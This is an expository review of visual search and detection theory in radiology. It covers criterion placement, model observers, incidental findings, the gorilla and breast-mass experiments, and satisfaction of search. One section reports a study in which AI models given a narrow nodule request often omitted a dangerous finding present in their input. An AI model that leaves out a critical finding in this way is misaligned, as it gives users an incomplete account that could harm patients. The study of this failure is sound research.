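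In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, people found fewer targets as the search area grew, but their false alarms hardly changed. With a fixed criterion, the maximum rule instead predicts more false alarms, because a larger area has more locations that could be mistaken for a target. The participants may have adopted a stricter criterion as the area grew, or they may have left more of it unchecked. Hit and false alarm rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the second violates the assumption that the reader uses every channel.

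### Where the criterion should be when disease is rare

*Ideal observer theory* (2008) explains that the best decision depends on prior knowledge and on the possible gains and losses. For a radiologist, prior knowledge includes the prevalence of the disease, and the losses come from missed disease and false alarms.

Let L be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence would be if the case were abnormal than if it were normal. Before looking, the odds of disease are prevalence/(1 − prevalence). After looking, they are L times that. Calling the case abnormal is the cheaper choice when these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The reader should therefore call the case abnormal when L is greater than:

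β = [(1 − prevalence)/prevalence] × [cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss]

Each cost is the extra harm compared with the right answer. For a single place with the bell curves described above, this puts the criterion at d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ on the scale of evidence. A reader with a d′ of 2 should then perform as follows:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
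|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 3.65 | 5% | 99.99% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 100 | −1.30 | 99.95% | 10% | 0.92 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 1.34 | 74% | 91% | 0.92 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, sensitivity at the optimal threshold falls from 84% to 5% when prevalence drops to 0.5%, even though the reader sees as well as before. When one case in 200 is abnormal, even quite suspicious evidence more often comes from a healthy patient. A screening programme would not weigh the two errors equally, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary recall. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the optimal threshold gives a sensitivity of 74% at the same prevalence.

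A ratio of about 100 is close to what radiologists' decisions imply. If the bell curves are roughly right and radiologists use the best criterion, the US tomosynthesis figures imply that they treat a missed cancer as about 106 times as bad as a false alarm. The estimate is rough because curves of a different shape would change it considerably.

We have no reason to expect observers to choose the same criterion as in the clinic when they are in a laboratory with half the cases abnormal and no patients to harm. Their sensitivity and specificity can therefore differ greatly from the clinical values even if their AUC matches. Eskew and colleagues used this effect to trace out ROC curves by putting the target in 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of trials on different days. But people may adjust their criterion less than is optimal under the formula, and the AUC stays fixed only if rare targets do not also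 change how carefully they search.

### Model observers and twelve radiologists

Linear model observers have long been the standard tool for judging image quality. They compare the image with a fixed template and add up the result. The most common type, the channelized Hotelling observer, first passes the image through a set of filters, called channels, that can imitate early human vision. These channels are not the M places in the formula. *Convolutional Neural Network Model Observers Discount Signal-like Anatomical Structures During Search* compared two linear models with a neural network on simulated breast scans containing a calcification or a mass. Twelve radiologists searched the same kind of scans.

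With one known location in a single slice, all three models had an AUC of about 0.999. The table shows how far the AUC fell as the number of candidate locations rose, up to 100,000 in a single slice and 10 million in a stack.

| Target and image | Channelized Hotelling observer | Filtered channel observer | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification, single slice | 0.229 | 0.242 | 0.009 |
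| Mass, single slice | 0.200 | 0.089 | 0.021 |
| Calcification, stack | 0.112 | 0.100 | About 0 |
| Mass, stack | 0.290 | 0.217 | 0.017 |

The researchers think the linear templates responded to normal structures that resembled the target, while the network had learned to ignore those structures. A test at one random location rarely includes such a structure, but a search of the whole breast includes all of them.

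The near-perfect scores at a known location may also have hidden an existing difference. Under the maximum rule, with one place to check, an observer with a d′ of 4.4 has an AUC of 0.999 and an observer with a d′ of 6 has an AUC of 0.99999, a difference too small for any ordinary experiment to detect. With 100,000 independent places, their AUCs would be 0.72 and 0.96.

In the search task, the radiologists beat both linear models at finding calcifications in single slices, and beat the Hotelling observer at finding masses in stacks. Their other differences from the linear models were not significant. The neural network did better than the radiologists in stacks and about as well in single slices. But in each condition, each radiologist saw only seven cases with a target and seven without, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

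The ranking of the models therefore depended on the task. Three models tied when the location was known, but the network had a clear lead in search. No pair of models reversed order. The study didn't test the radiologists at known locations, so it can't show whether their position relative to the models would also change.

Radiologists, however, were worse at finding calcifications in stacks than in single slices, while all three models were better. In stacks, the network found calcifications more easily than masses, while radiologists found masses more easily. A manufacturer who relied on the network to choose how to show calcifications would therefore pick stacks, which radiologists find harder. The researchers attribute these differences to peripheral vision, which the models do not have to rely on.

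### What the formula leaves out

Real channels are correlated, because neighbouring places in a breast contain similar tissue and neighbouring slices look almost the same. If the noise in all ten channels rose and fell together, the AUC would stay at 0.92 despite the nine extra places. A scan with millions of pixels therefore has far fewer than millions of independent places, and there is no simple way to count them. Clinical accuracy is therefore hard to predict from the formula, even for a radiologist whose d′ is known.

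The formula also uses the same d′ whether or not the reader knows the location. Kavuri, Gifford and Das (2026), in *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks*, cite work by Abbey and Eckstein suggesting that people may rely on finer or coarser detail depending on whether they know where to look. If so, a reader who has to search relies on different detail as well as having more places to check.

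Memory is another limit. *Concurrent evaluation of independently cued features during perceptual decisions and saccadic targeting* describes a version of the maximum rule in which the observer compares every object with every remembered target. Searching ten places for three kinds of lesion instead of one would raise the number of comparisons from 10 to 30, and for a d′ of 2 the AUC would drop from 0.77 to 0.69. Even this assumes that the reader remembers all three kinds equally well throughout the case.

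The formula also leaves out eye movements, because it gives every location the same d′ regardless of its distance from the point of gaze. *Medical image quality metrics for foveated model observers* (2021) instead measured how visible targets were at different distances from the point of gaze, and weighted the results by where observers looked. This predicted human performance in slices and stacks better than the alternatives tested. Zhang and Eckstein went further and built an ideal searcher that has human-like peripheral vision and accounts for the similarity of neighbouring slices.

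In single slices, failing to look at a lesion seems to be a smaller problem. Kavuri and colleagues had six physicists and engineers search simulated breast slices for lesions, and only 4% of the lesions were missed because nobody looked at them.

One observer's ratings indicated that a much larger group of lesions, 25%, could not be told apart from the background even when a box marked the spot. The main obstacle to detecting those lesions is distinguishing them from the background, which a known-location test measures.

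Finally, the formula allows for only one target. If a case had two and the reader judged each place separately, the second would give the reader another chance to call the case abnormal. But Rakusen, Eich and Adamo (2025) note in *Dig a Little Deeper* that radiologists are more likely to miss a second abnormality after finding a first. Finding one target therefore affects whether the reader finds the other.

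### Accuracy and differences in accuracy

The AUC of 0.77 for ten places and the sensitivities in the table of criteria are predictions of absolute performance. They are only as good as the values of d′, M and the costs used to calculate them, and nobody knows these values well for clinical reading. The drop in AUC from 0.92 to 0.77 is a prediction of a difference. Swensson and Judy's results support predictions of differences, at least when researchers have measured d′ in the same people on the same images.

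Most laboratory studies compare two ways of showing or reading images. Suppose that better image processing raises d′ from 2 to 2.5. The formula predicts that the AUC will rise by 0.04 with one place to check and by 0.09 with ten, so the gain in a known-location experiment would be less than half as large as the gain in a search of ten places.

An aid that tells the reader where to look, by contrast, works by reducing M, so it will show no benefit in an experiment that already gives away the location. This can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method raises d′ to 2.5 but leaves ten places to check, while another leaves d′ at 2 but narrows the search to two places. The first has the higher AUC when the location is known (0.96 against 0.92), but the second has the higher AUC in a search (0.88 against 0.85).

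Experiments on image compression found no such reversal. Eckstein, Pham and Abbey added simulated defects to real X-ray images of coronary arteries and compressed them with either JPEG or the newer JPEG 2000. Knowing which defect to look for helped the model observers, and helped people somewhat less. At low compression, JPEG gave better results whether or not the observer knew which defect to look for. A follow-up, *Optimization of model observer performance for signal known exactly but variable tasks* (Eckstein, Zhang and colleagues, 2003), tuned the JPEG 2000 settings for a model that knew the defect in each image. The new settings improved human performance by 18–24%, including when people did not know which defect to expect. Compression changes how visible the defect is, which corresponds to a change in d′. Neither experiment tested an aid that narrows where to look, so neither shows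 whether knowing the target would reverse a comparison involving AI marks.

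## Experiments in which readers do not know what abnormality to expect

In detection theory, each kind of lesion a reader has to consider is one more chance for healthy tissue to look suspicious. Only experiments can show how well people keep several kinds in mind and how often they miss one they weren't thinking about.

### How precisely the searcher knows the target

In most laboratory searches, the target stays the same for many trials. In *How fast can you change your mind?*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues changed it from trial to trial and told observers what to look for just before each display. When the cue was an exact picture of the target, showing it a fifth of a second before the display was enough for observers to search as quickly and efficiently as they did when the target never changed. Word cues took longer to have an effect and never worked as well.

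A vague description of the target can hinder search by giving the eyes less guidance about where to go and by making the target harder to recognise once they get there. Williams and Drew, who draw on experiments by Hout and Goldinger, conclude that people search best with precise information such as a picture, and worse with a word or a category ("cats" instead of Garfield). They consider the radiologist's task a worst case by that standard.

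Even people who have seen a picture of their target remember it inexactly. Three experiments in *Do you know what you're looking for?* (Goetz and Neider, 2026) found that people guide their search with a mental representation coarser than the target itself, including when the target is a real-world object. How coarse it was depended partly on how precisely they had first taken in the target. The students in Klein and colleagues' experiment could see the picture throughout the search, so they had about as much help as a description can give.

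A radiologist who reads "?nodule" on a request form has only a word to go on, but has seen many nodules and so probably learns much more from it than a student would. Experiments with everyday objects and untrained observers may therefore overstate how much more a picture helps than a word when the reader knows the abnormality well.

### Searching for several things at once

In hybrid search, people memorise several targets and then look for any of them in a display. Search time rises with the logarithm of the number of targets, so going from 50 targets to 100 adds about as much time as going from 2 to 4. Experiments have found this pattern with lists of up to 500 specific objects. People find categories harder. They easily memorise up to eight, such as "plants" or "furniture", but not a hundred, and they take longer to find a member of a category than a particular object. *The Manifestation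 of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* illustrates the difference with looking for your own keys in a bag and looking for any vegetable in a shop.

In *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) combined the two kinds of target to imitate the problem of incidental findings in radiology. These are abnormalities that may matter to the patient but were not the reason for the examination, such as signs of lung cancer on an X-ray taken to check for pneumonia. One review they cite found incidental findings in 24% of a mixed collection of cases. Many turn out to be harmless, but radiologists are expected to report those that matter and sometimes miss them.

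In this "mixed hybrid" task, each observer memorised three specific objects, such as one particular rabbit, and three categories, such as masks. The specific objects stood for the suspected diagnosis and the categories for possible incidental findings. After passing a memory test, observers searched displays of 4 to 16 photographs and reported whether any target was present. Twelve people took part in each of three experiments.

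| Experiment | Share of targets that came from a category | Specific targets missed | Category targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 27% |
| 2, categories rare | 20% | 5% | 37.5% |
| 2, equal shares | 50% | 9% | 23% |
| 2, categories common | 80% | 17% | 14% |
| 3, up to two targets per display | 20% | 3.6% | 36.6% |

The observers knew about all six targets, and a mask is easy to recognise, but they still missed more than a third of the category targets when these were rare. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience how long to keep searching. If they find the specific targets quickly, they settle on a search time that suits those targets but is too short for the others.

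The first experiment offers some support for this. When no target was present, observers stopped searching slightly sooner in the mixed task than in the all-category task, where they looked for six categories. They also missed more category targets in the mixed task, though the difference narrowly missed significance under the researchers' strict correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0037 against a threshold of 0.0033). Mixing in easy targets therefore probably makes observers miss more category targets, but some of the misses occur because categories are hard to search for anyway.

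How often a target appears matters at least as much as how well it is defined. When category targets were four times as common as specific ones, observers missed the two kinds about equally often. In the conditions with the largest gaps between the two, a category target appeared in only about one in six to one in ten trials, and observers had to watch for three categories. The tenfold gap in the third experiment therefore reflects both vague descriptions and rarity.

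### Reminders and checklists

Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, first tried to reduce these misses with reminders. On every tenth trial, a red box surrounded one object, usually a member of one of the categories, and observers only had to decide whether that object was a target. The reminders made no difference to the other trials, where observers still missed about 30% of category targets. Cutting the list to one object and one category barely helped, with 26% missed, so forgetting was not the main cause.

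Observers then answered two questions about each display, one about the specific targets and one about the categories. Observers missed 35% of the category targets. They spent a little over two seconds on the first question and only about one on the second, so they hadn't really searched again.

When observers had to complete a full checklist, clicking "yes" or "no" for each of the six targets on every trial, they missed about 18% of the category targets, half the rate in the earlier experiment with the same mix of trials. But each trial took about 8.5 seconds, much longer than before, and the list had only six entries. Nartker and colleagues point out that a lung or an abdomen has very many possible incidental findings, and that clinicians would rebel if they had to answer for each one.

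On the reminder trials, observers correctly identified 98% of the category targets inside the red boxes, so they could recognise the targets once something directed them to the right object. This suggests that a mark from detection software could be especially useful for an abnormality the reader isn't thinking about, as long as the reader recognises it on sight. Single-target experiments can't measure that benefit, because their observers are always thinking about the target.

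### A breast mass in a search for lung nodules

In the best-known experiment on unexpected objects in medical images, Drew, Võ and Wolfe put a picture of a gorilla into the last of five chest CT scans that 24 radiologists were searching for lung nodules. The gorilla was 48 times the size of the average nodule, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something plainly visible while attending to another task.

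The gorilla experiment shows that experts can also miss unexpected objects, but it provides little evidence about missed disease, because radiologists are supposed to look for tumours and, as Wolfe and colleagues concede, none of them is looking for gorillas.

Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, therefore used a real abnormality. Fifty radiologists, half of them still in training, searched a practice scan and then six chest CT scans, with instructions to click on every lung nodule of 3 mm or more. The last scan came from a patient with lung nodules, swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across. The mass appeared in 17 of the 66 slices and was about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules.

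After the last scan, the radiologists answered yes-or-no questions about whether the case had seemed different and whether they had noticed any other medically relevant finding. They then answered two more, specifically about signs of breast cancer and of swollen lymph nodes. This gave them a chance to report the mass if they had seen it but hadn't clicked on it because it wasn't a nodule. Even so, 33 of the 50 (66%) reported no sign of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) reported no swollen lymph nodes.

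The true figure for the mass could be slightly higher. Two of the 17 radiologists who reported seeing signs of breast cancer had just said they noticed nothing else of medical relevance, so the direct question may have prompted them.

To check that the abnormalities were visible, the researchers showed the same scan and a normal one to 30 other radiologists online. This time the radiologists ticked what they saw on a list that included lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. Only one (3%) missed the mass and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. Nobody ticked either abnormality for the normal scan, so the high detection rate did not come from people ticking everything.

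Experience made no detectable difference. The radiologists who reported the mass averaged 12.8 years of experience and those who missed it averaged 12.1, and the two groups found about 60% and 58% of the nodules. Specialists in chest imaging did no better than the others. Those who reported the mass had looked at it for longer, 2.3 seconds on average against 0.5, but the evidence for this difference was weak. The difference is also hard to interpret, since noticing something makes people look at it for longer.

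Location may explain why more radiologists missed the mass than the lymph nodes. The mass was outside the chest wall, while the lymph nodes were inside it, closer to where the radiologists were searching. A reader who has learned where nodules occur can find them faster by ignoring the rest of the image, but is then more likely to miss anything elsewhere.

### What the clinical request tells the reader

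Radiologists in practice know less about what to expect than the students in a single-target experiment, but more than the participants in the gorilla experiment. They usually know why the patient had the scan. Wu and Wolfe add that radiologists are trained to detect incidental findings and may have search strategies for abnormalities that the request does not mention. They have a fair idea of what else the scan could show.

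How much readers know about which abnormality to expect depends on the work. The main target is the same all day in lung cancer screening but changes from patient to patient in general radiology. Nartker and colleagues report that some clinicians deliberately look at the image with no question in mind before reading the patient's record.

Clinical history gives the reader information about the target and generally helps. Williams and colleagues cite a systematic review by Loy and Irwig which found that history improves sensitivity for the abnormalities it concerns. But a history of cough and fever may also make the reader's criterion for pneumonia more lenient, which would raise both sensitivity and false alarms. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, a news article on a study by Yapp and colleagues, reports that knowing the history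 improved performance in most cases but sometimes led to diagnoses of disease without clinical correlation.

A history can also point readers away from the problem. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites a study in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists asked to rule out melanoma missed signs of iron toxicity. Williams and colleagues do not conclude that radiologists would be better off without the history. If a history steers attention, it should help whenever it is right, and counting the cases where it was wrong would not show that benefit.

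Radiologists do search with a particular abnormality in mind, but a single-target experiment always names the target, so it leaves out misses that happen because the reader was looking for something else. It will probably underestimate how much readers miss in total and overestimate the share of misses caused by poor peripheral vision or incomplete scrolling. These errors should be smaller for mammography, where the reader is nearly always looking for breast cancer, than for abdominal CT, which can show disease in a dozen organs.

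### Could the experiments exaggerate the misses?

The 66% figure comes from 50 radiologists but only one case. Its 95% confidence interval, about 52% to 78%, reflects only uncertainty about which radiologists took part and doesn't cover other abnormalities. In the same scan, the same radiologists missed the lymph nodes less than half as often, so the miss rate depends a great deal on what the abnormality is and where it lies.

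Researchers can't easily fix this by adding more cases, because once a radiologist has been asked about breast cancer, they will look for surprises in every later scan. This is probably one reason the field is small. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* identified only five papers that specifically investigated the phenomenon in radiology.

The instruction to "mark all nodules" was also narrower than most clinical requests. It defined success as finding nodules, whereas a clinical radiologist is responsible for any significant finding in the scan. By the last case, the participants had done the nodule task several times in a row. They had no information about the patient and knew that nobody's care depended on their answers.

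The radiologists also did not have to write a report. A radiologist who has to describe the lymph nodes and the chest wall has a reason to look at them. In the checklist experiment, misses fell by half when people had to answer for every target, which suggests how much this might matter. The radiologists also saw the scan only at the brightness setting for lungs, while clinical readers would normally use one for soft tissue as well. However, the researchers chose this case because the mass was clearly visible at the lung setting.

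The comparison group, by contrast, was helped by a list that included "a breast mass", which a request for a lung scan would not normally mention. The list may also have made people readier to report things, as 14 of the 30 ticked pneumonia, which the researchers do not list among the abnormalities in that scan. These radiologists also read two scans instead of seven and did not have to click on dozens of nodules. The miss rates of 66% and 3% therefore come from an unusually narrow task and an unusually helpful one. For this mass, the miss rate in ordinary clinical reading probably lies between the two. For a subtle abnormality it could be higher, as Williams and colleagues expect.

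The mixed hybrid experiments have almost the opposite weaknesses. Each observer did hundreds of trials and knew every target, so the results don't depend on one surprise. But the observers were untrained, the displays were rows of everyday objects, and observers had only a few seconds for each display. The "specific" target was the same photograph every time, which is far more exact than any description of a lung nodule. This probably made specific targets too easy to find and widened the gap. Both kinds of experiment still show that people miss more of what they are not mainly looking for. Their agreement supports the direction of the effect, but neither gives a miss rate that would apply to the clinic.

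There is also some clinical evidence. Williams and colleagues cite reports of lung cancers that were visible in retrospect on bone X-rays that had been read as normal. However, someone who knows that the patient had lung cancer may find it easier to see on the old image than any reader could have at the time. *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists* (Schill, Gray and Brady, 2023) describes evidence that prior information about an image changes how people see it as well as what they decide.

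### AI models that are asked about one finding

Software that looks for only one kind of abnormality cannot detect any others. Klein and colleagues' calcification network, for example, could not mark a mass. General-purpose AI models can describe many kinds of finding, and Shin tested whether they still do so when the user asks about only one.

The main experiment used 64 written descriptions of scans. Each included a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest compresses the lung and heart. Four models received each description with three instructions. The open instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, the focused one was to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the exclusive one was to report the nodule and mention nothing else. Two of the four models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged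 whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding. Haiku's results stayed the same when GPT-4o mini alone judged its answers.

With the open request, the models mentioned it nearly every time. With the focused request, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. With the exclusive request, none of them mentioned it.

Shin also gave 24 of the descriptions to three more capable models. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow request, though only nine pairs of usable answers remained for the focused request. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, even when told not to. How often a narrow request led to the omission therefore varied by model, and greater capability did not reliably prevent it. These tests date from June 2026, and later models may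 behave differently.

One objection is that the models were just following instructions. Shin replies that the people who missed the gorilla were too. This reply works better for the focused request than for the exclusive one, where the user had asked the model to leave out the finding. A request for a nodule work-up does not forbid a warning about a collapsed lung, and a human colleague would be expected to give one.

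Unlike the radiologists, however, the models did not have to detect the dangerous finding, because it was written in the text they received. Most of the radiologists, when asked directly about breast cancer, said they had seen no sign of it. The experiment with written descriptions shows what a model reports, but not what it can find in a scan.

In a second experiment, Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the models either to count the ribs or to describe everything they saw. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting ribs, but nearly always did when asked to describe the image. The two Claude models mentioned it about half the time while counting. This experiment closely copies the gorilla experiment and has the same weakness, since a star is not a disease. In a small pilot with real X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open question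 and left it out when counting ribs, but the judges disagreed too often for Shin to measure the effect reliably.

A second model that checked the first one's work solved the problem in the written cases. GPT-4o mini had mentioned none of the 24 dangerous findings in its nodule reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was then given each report with the original description and told to flag anything critical that was missing, and it caught all 24. It also raised three false alerts on 24 matched descriptions without a dangerous finding. Its success is not very surprising, because the instruction was close to the open request that had worked from the start, but it does show that the information is easy to recover if somebody asks for it.

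For radiologists, the main risk is that the software covers only the abnormality they are already looking for. A radiologist looking for nodules with software that reports only nodules could get accurate results for the nodules but no prompt to look at the breast. If the radiologist also takes the lack of other alerts as reassurance, the software could make missing a breast abnormality more likely. Shin raises this possibility but tested no human readers, so the size of the effect is unknown. A single-target study could not detect it either, because its cases contain only the abnormality the software looks for. Measuring it would require cases with serious abnormalities that the software does not cover, and comparing how many of those abnormalities radiologists report with and without the software.

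## Experiments with more than one abnormality in a case

A reader can also miss an abnormality because the same case contains another one. Radiologists described this in the 1960s and called it "satisfaction of search", on the theory that a reader who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. Many psychologists prefer "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, review the work in radiology and psychology and cite an estimate that such misses make up as much as a third of certain kinds of reading error. Single-target experiments can't measure these misses because no case has a second abnormality.

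### The same radiograph with and without a nodule

Kevin Berbaum and colleagues at the University of Iowa set the standard design in 1990. Researchers start with a set of chest radiographs, about half of which show a "native" abnormality (one the patient really had, such as a rib fracture or pneumonia). They copy every radiograph and add a simulated lung nodule to the copy. Radiologists read both versions, report whatever looks abnormal and rate their confidence. The researchers score only the responses about the native abnormality.

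The two versions of the radiograph are identical apart from the nodule, so a difference in detection can't come from one being harder than the other. Without the nodule, the case has at most one abnormality, as in a single-target experiment. The drop in detection when the nodule is present shows how much a single-target result would overstate detection of that abnormality in a patient who also has a nodule.

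Readers might report fewer native abnormalities when a nodule is present because they have become worse at telling abnormal from normal, or because they want more evidence before they report anything else. Radiographs with no native abnormality help to separate these explanations. Suppose that, without a nodule, readers report 70% of native abnormalities and wrongly report one on 20% of the radiographs that have none. Under the bell-curve model of detection theory, their AUC is 0.83. Suppose that, with a nodule, they report only 60% of native abnormalities. If false reports stay at 20%, the AUC falls to 0.78, so the readers have become worse at telling abnormal from normal. If false reports fall to 13%, the AUC stays at 0.83, so the readers only want more evidence before reporting.

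Adamo and colleagues call the loss of detection Type I and the reluctance to report Type II. Both are equally bad for the patient, since the radiologist misses the same number of abnormalities either way. But if readers have only become more reluctant to report, an AUC from a single-target study could still hold for patients with several abnormalities, while the study's sensitivity estimate would be too high for them.

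### From film to digital images

The early experiments used film and found a loss of detection. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) repeated the design with digital radiographs. Twenty radiologists read the radiographs with and without an added nodule. The nodule had no effect on accuracy (p = 0.93), but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities. When the researchers reanalysed the film experiments with the same methods, they found the same reluctance alongside the loss of detection.

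Caldwell, Ellingson and colleagues (2013), in *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, did the same with chest CT. Eighteen residents and fellows read 70 scans, and another 14 read a set with more conspicuous abnormalities.

| Images | Ability to tell abnormal from normal | Native abnormalities reported, without → with the nodule | False reports, without → with the nodule |
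|---|---|---|---|
| Chest film, 1990 and 2000 | Fell | 52% → 45% | 19% → 15% |
| Digital chest radiographs, 2015 | No change | 35% → 29% | 12% → 8% |
| Chest CT, 2013 | No change | Fell | Fell |

The percentages are midpoints between the readers' strictest and most lenient criteria. The false reports exclude nodules.

Berbaum and colleagues conclude that the effect has changed since the days of film. They don't know why, but suggest it may be because radiologists now train and work differently. The comparison across decades is difficult because readers in the digital study reported only about a third of the native abnormalities even without a nodule, compared with half in the film studies. This left less room for a nodule to reduce detection.

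In CT, readers' apparent reluctance to report abnormalities may partly be a failure to look, since readers who skip part of a scan will find fewer abnormalities and also make fewer false reports. Caldwell and colleagues found that readers spent less time on slices with no abnormality when the scan contained a nodule. *Satisfaction of search* reports that readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that held the nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest. With digital radiographs, the nodule did not significantly change how long radiologists looked (p = 0.58), so reluctance is the more natural explanation there.

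Caldwell and colleagues compare their result to abdominal examinations that use a contrast agent, a dye that makes some structures stand out. According to Adamo and colleagues, readers made more of these misses on contrast images than on plain films, possibly because the bright areas drew attention away from everything else.

*The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities* (2016) reports that having readers go through a checklist aloud did not reduce the effect, although a checklist might be expected to counter reluctance. A checklist did halve misses in the experiments by Nartker and colleagues, but it had only six entries, far fewer than a chest radiograph would need.

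### Looking for nodules only, or for anything

Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues (2013) came closest to directly testing whether single-target results carry over, in *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest*. They reversed the usual design by scoring the detection of nodules and adding other diseases. Fifteen residents and fellows read 51 chest CT scans, 24 of them with subtle nodules. The scans appeared both with and without the other abnormalities, in mixed order.

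The added abnormalities did not affect nodule detection. Readers detected nodules poorly with or without them, and Schartz and colleagues suggest that performance was already too low to fall much further.

The researchers then invited readers back for a session that contained only the scans without the added abnormalities, so readers had to search only for nodules. Accuracy rose substantially. These scans had the same nodules in both sessions and nothing else to find, so the difference was that readers no longer had to watch for other diseases.

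A single-target experiment can overstate detection even for patients who have only one abnormality. Some of the improvement in the focused session may have come from familiarity, because readers had already seen the scans. The result still fits what detection theory predicts for a reader who has more kinds of target to consider.

### Why one abnormality might hide another

There are three main explanations, and they don't exclude each other.

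The original explanation for missed second abnormalities is that readers stop searching too early. Berbaum's group timed radiologists in 1991 and found that they spent as long on chest radiographs with two abnormalities as on those with one. This is evidence against early stopping, but it isn't decisive, because readers in the CT experiment cut short their search of the other slices even though their total time hardly changed. Samuel and colleagues did find shorter reading times for radiographs with two abnormalities, but they set a 30-second limit, and readers ran out of time on more than 80% of trials.

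Experiments with simple displays have also given mixed results. Observers rarely stop immediately after finding a first target. However, Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which people who searched for less time after the first target missed more second targets, even after the researchers controlled for each person's ability to sustain attention. Another study found that people who did not expect a second target gave up sooner.

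The best evidence for early stopping comes from the 2026 experiment with faint faces in forest scenes. Each scene had three versions, one with an easy face, one with a hard face and one with both, and each participant saw only one version. The 60 untrained participants missed more of the hard faces when an easy one was also present, and those who stopped soonest after finding the easy face showed the largest effect. A smaller group of radiologists also stopped early. But participants had to average 30 seconds per image, and a deadline encourages people to stop. The researchers set this limit because radiologists also work under time pressure. How much early stopping matters in the clinic may therefore depend on how busy the department is.

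The perceptual-set explanation is that finding one abnormality primes the reader to look for more of the same. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical. They still missed some identical ones, so priming can't fully explain the misses. The evidence in radiology comes from patients with several injuries, where radiologists showed a smaller effect when both fractures were minor than when one was major and one minor. That is consistent with priming, but Berbaum's group did not measure how alike the fractures looked. Another possible explanation is that subtle fractures take more attention to detect.

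The resource-depletion explanation is that a found target keeps occupying attention and memory. When Cain and Mitroff removed the first target from the display as soon as the observer found it, observers missed fewer second targets. People are also more likely to miss a second target if their eyes land on it about 200 to 500 milliseconds after landing on the first. Clutter around a target made it harder to detect only when people had already found another target. Nobody had tested this explanation directly in radiology by the time of the review, and it does not specify why a found target should keep using up resources.

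Adamo and colleagues try to combine all three. They propose that the found target becomes the searcher's template, the mental picture that guides search. The template takes up working memory and biases search towards similar targets, but it fades with time, so people who search for longer recover from these effects. They acknowledge that the theory is largely untested.

These explanations all concern looking or recognising. None obviously predicts the digital radiograph result, in which radiologists looked for as long and told abnormal from normal as well as before, but were more reluctant to report abnormalities.

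### Were the missed abnormalities ever looked at?

Eye-tracking results differ between the two fields. Observers searching simple displays never looked at about half of the second targets they missed, whereas radiology readers had looked at most of theirs. Samuel and colleagues found that readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed on chest radiographs. In trauma patients whose first injury was a major fracture, readers had looked at all the second fractures they missed.

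Adamo and colleagues give two reasons why missed abnormalities in radiology are more likely to have been looked at than missed targets in simple displays. Radiologists know where abnormalities tend to occur, while targets in a simple display can be anywhere. A lesion can also closely resemble the normal anatomy around it, so a radiologist can look straight at it without recognising it, while a T among Ls is unmistakable once somebody looks at it. But nearly all of the radiology evidence comes from single flat images. In a CT stack, where readers neglected some slices, the share of missed abnormalities that nobody looked at may be closer to the figure for simple displays.

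Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000), in *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, tested whether readers failed to recognise the abnormalities they missed or recognised and dismissed them. Twenty readers described aloud what they were looking at as they read 58 chest radiographs. They had mostly said nothing about the abnormalities they missed, which points to a failure of recognition. Talking also reduced the satisfaction of search effect, perhaps because it led readers to go through the image more systematically. The misses that remained may therefore not be typical.

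Results from the simple displays suggest that AI marks could prevent up to about half of these misses by drawing readers' eyes to places they had not looked. For chest radiographs, most of any benefit would have to come from making readers reconsider a spot they had already looked at.

### Four ways to calculate the effect

In a typical experiment, people look for T shapes among shapes resembling an L. One T is dark and easy to see, and the other is pale and hard to see. Psychologists test whether people are worse at finding the pale T when they have also found the dark one. They have changed how they calculate this effect several times, and its size depends heavily on the method they use.

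Adamo and colleagues applied four published methods to one set of data. The last column gives Cohen's d, the size of the effect in standard deviations.

| Method | Two-target trials used to score the pale T | Compared with | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleck | Observer found the dark T, first or second | Trials with a pale T alone | 0.93 |
| Cain | Observer found the dark T first | Trials with a pale T alone | 1.63 |
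| Adamo | Observer found the dark T first | The same displays with the dark T replaced by a distractor | 1.50 |
| Becker | Observer found the dark T first | The rate expected if the two Ts had no influence on each other | 0.95 |

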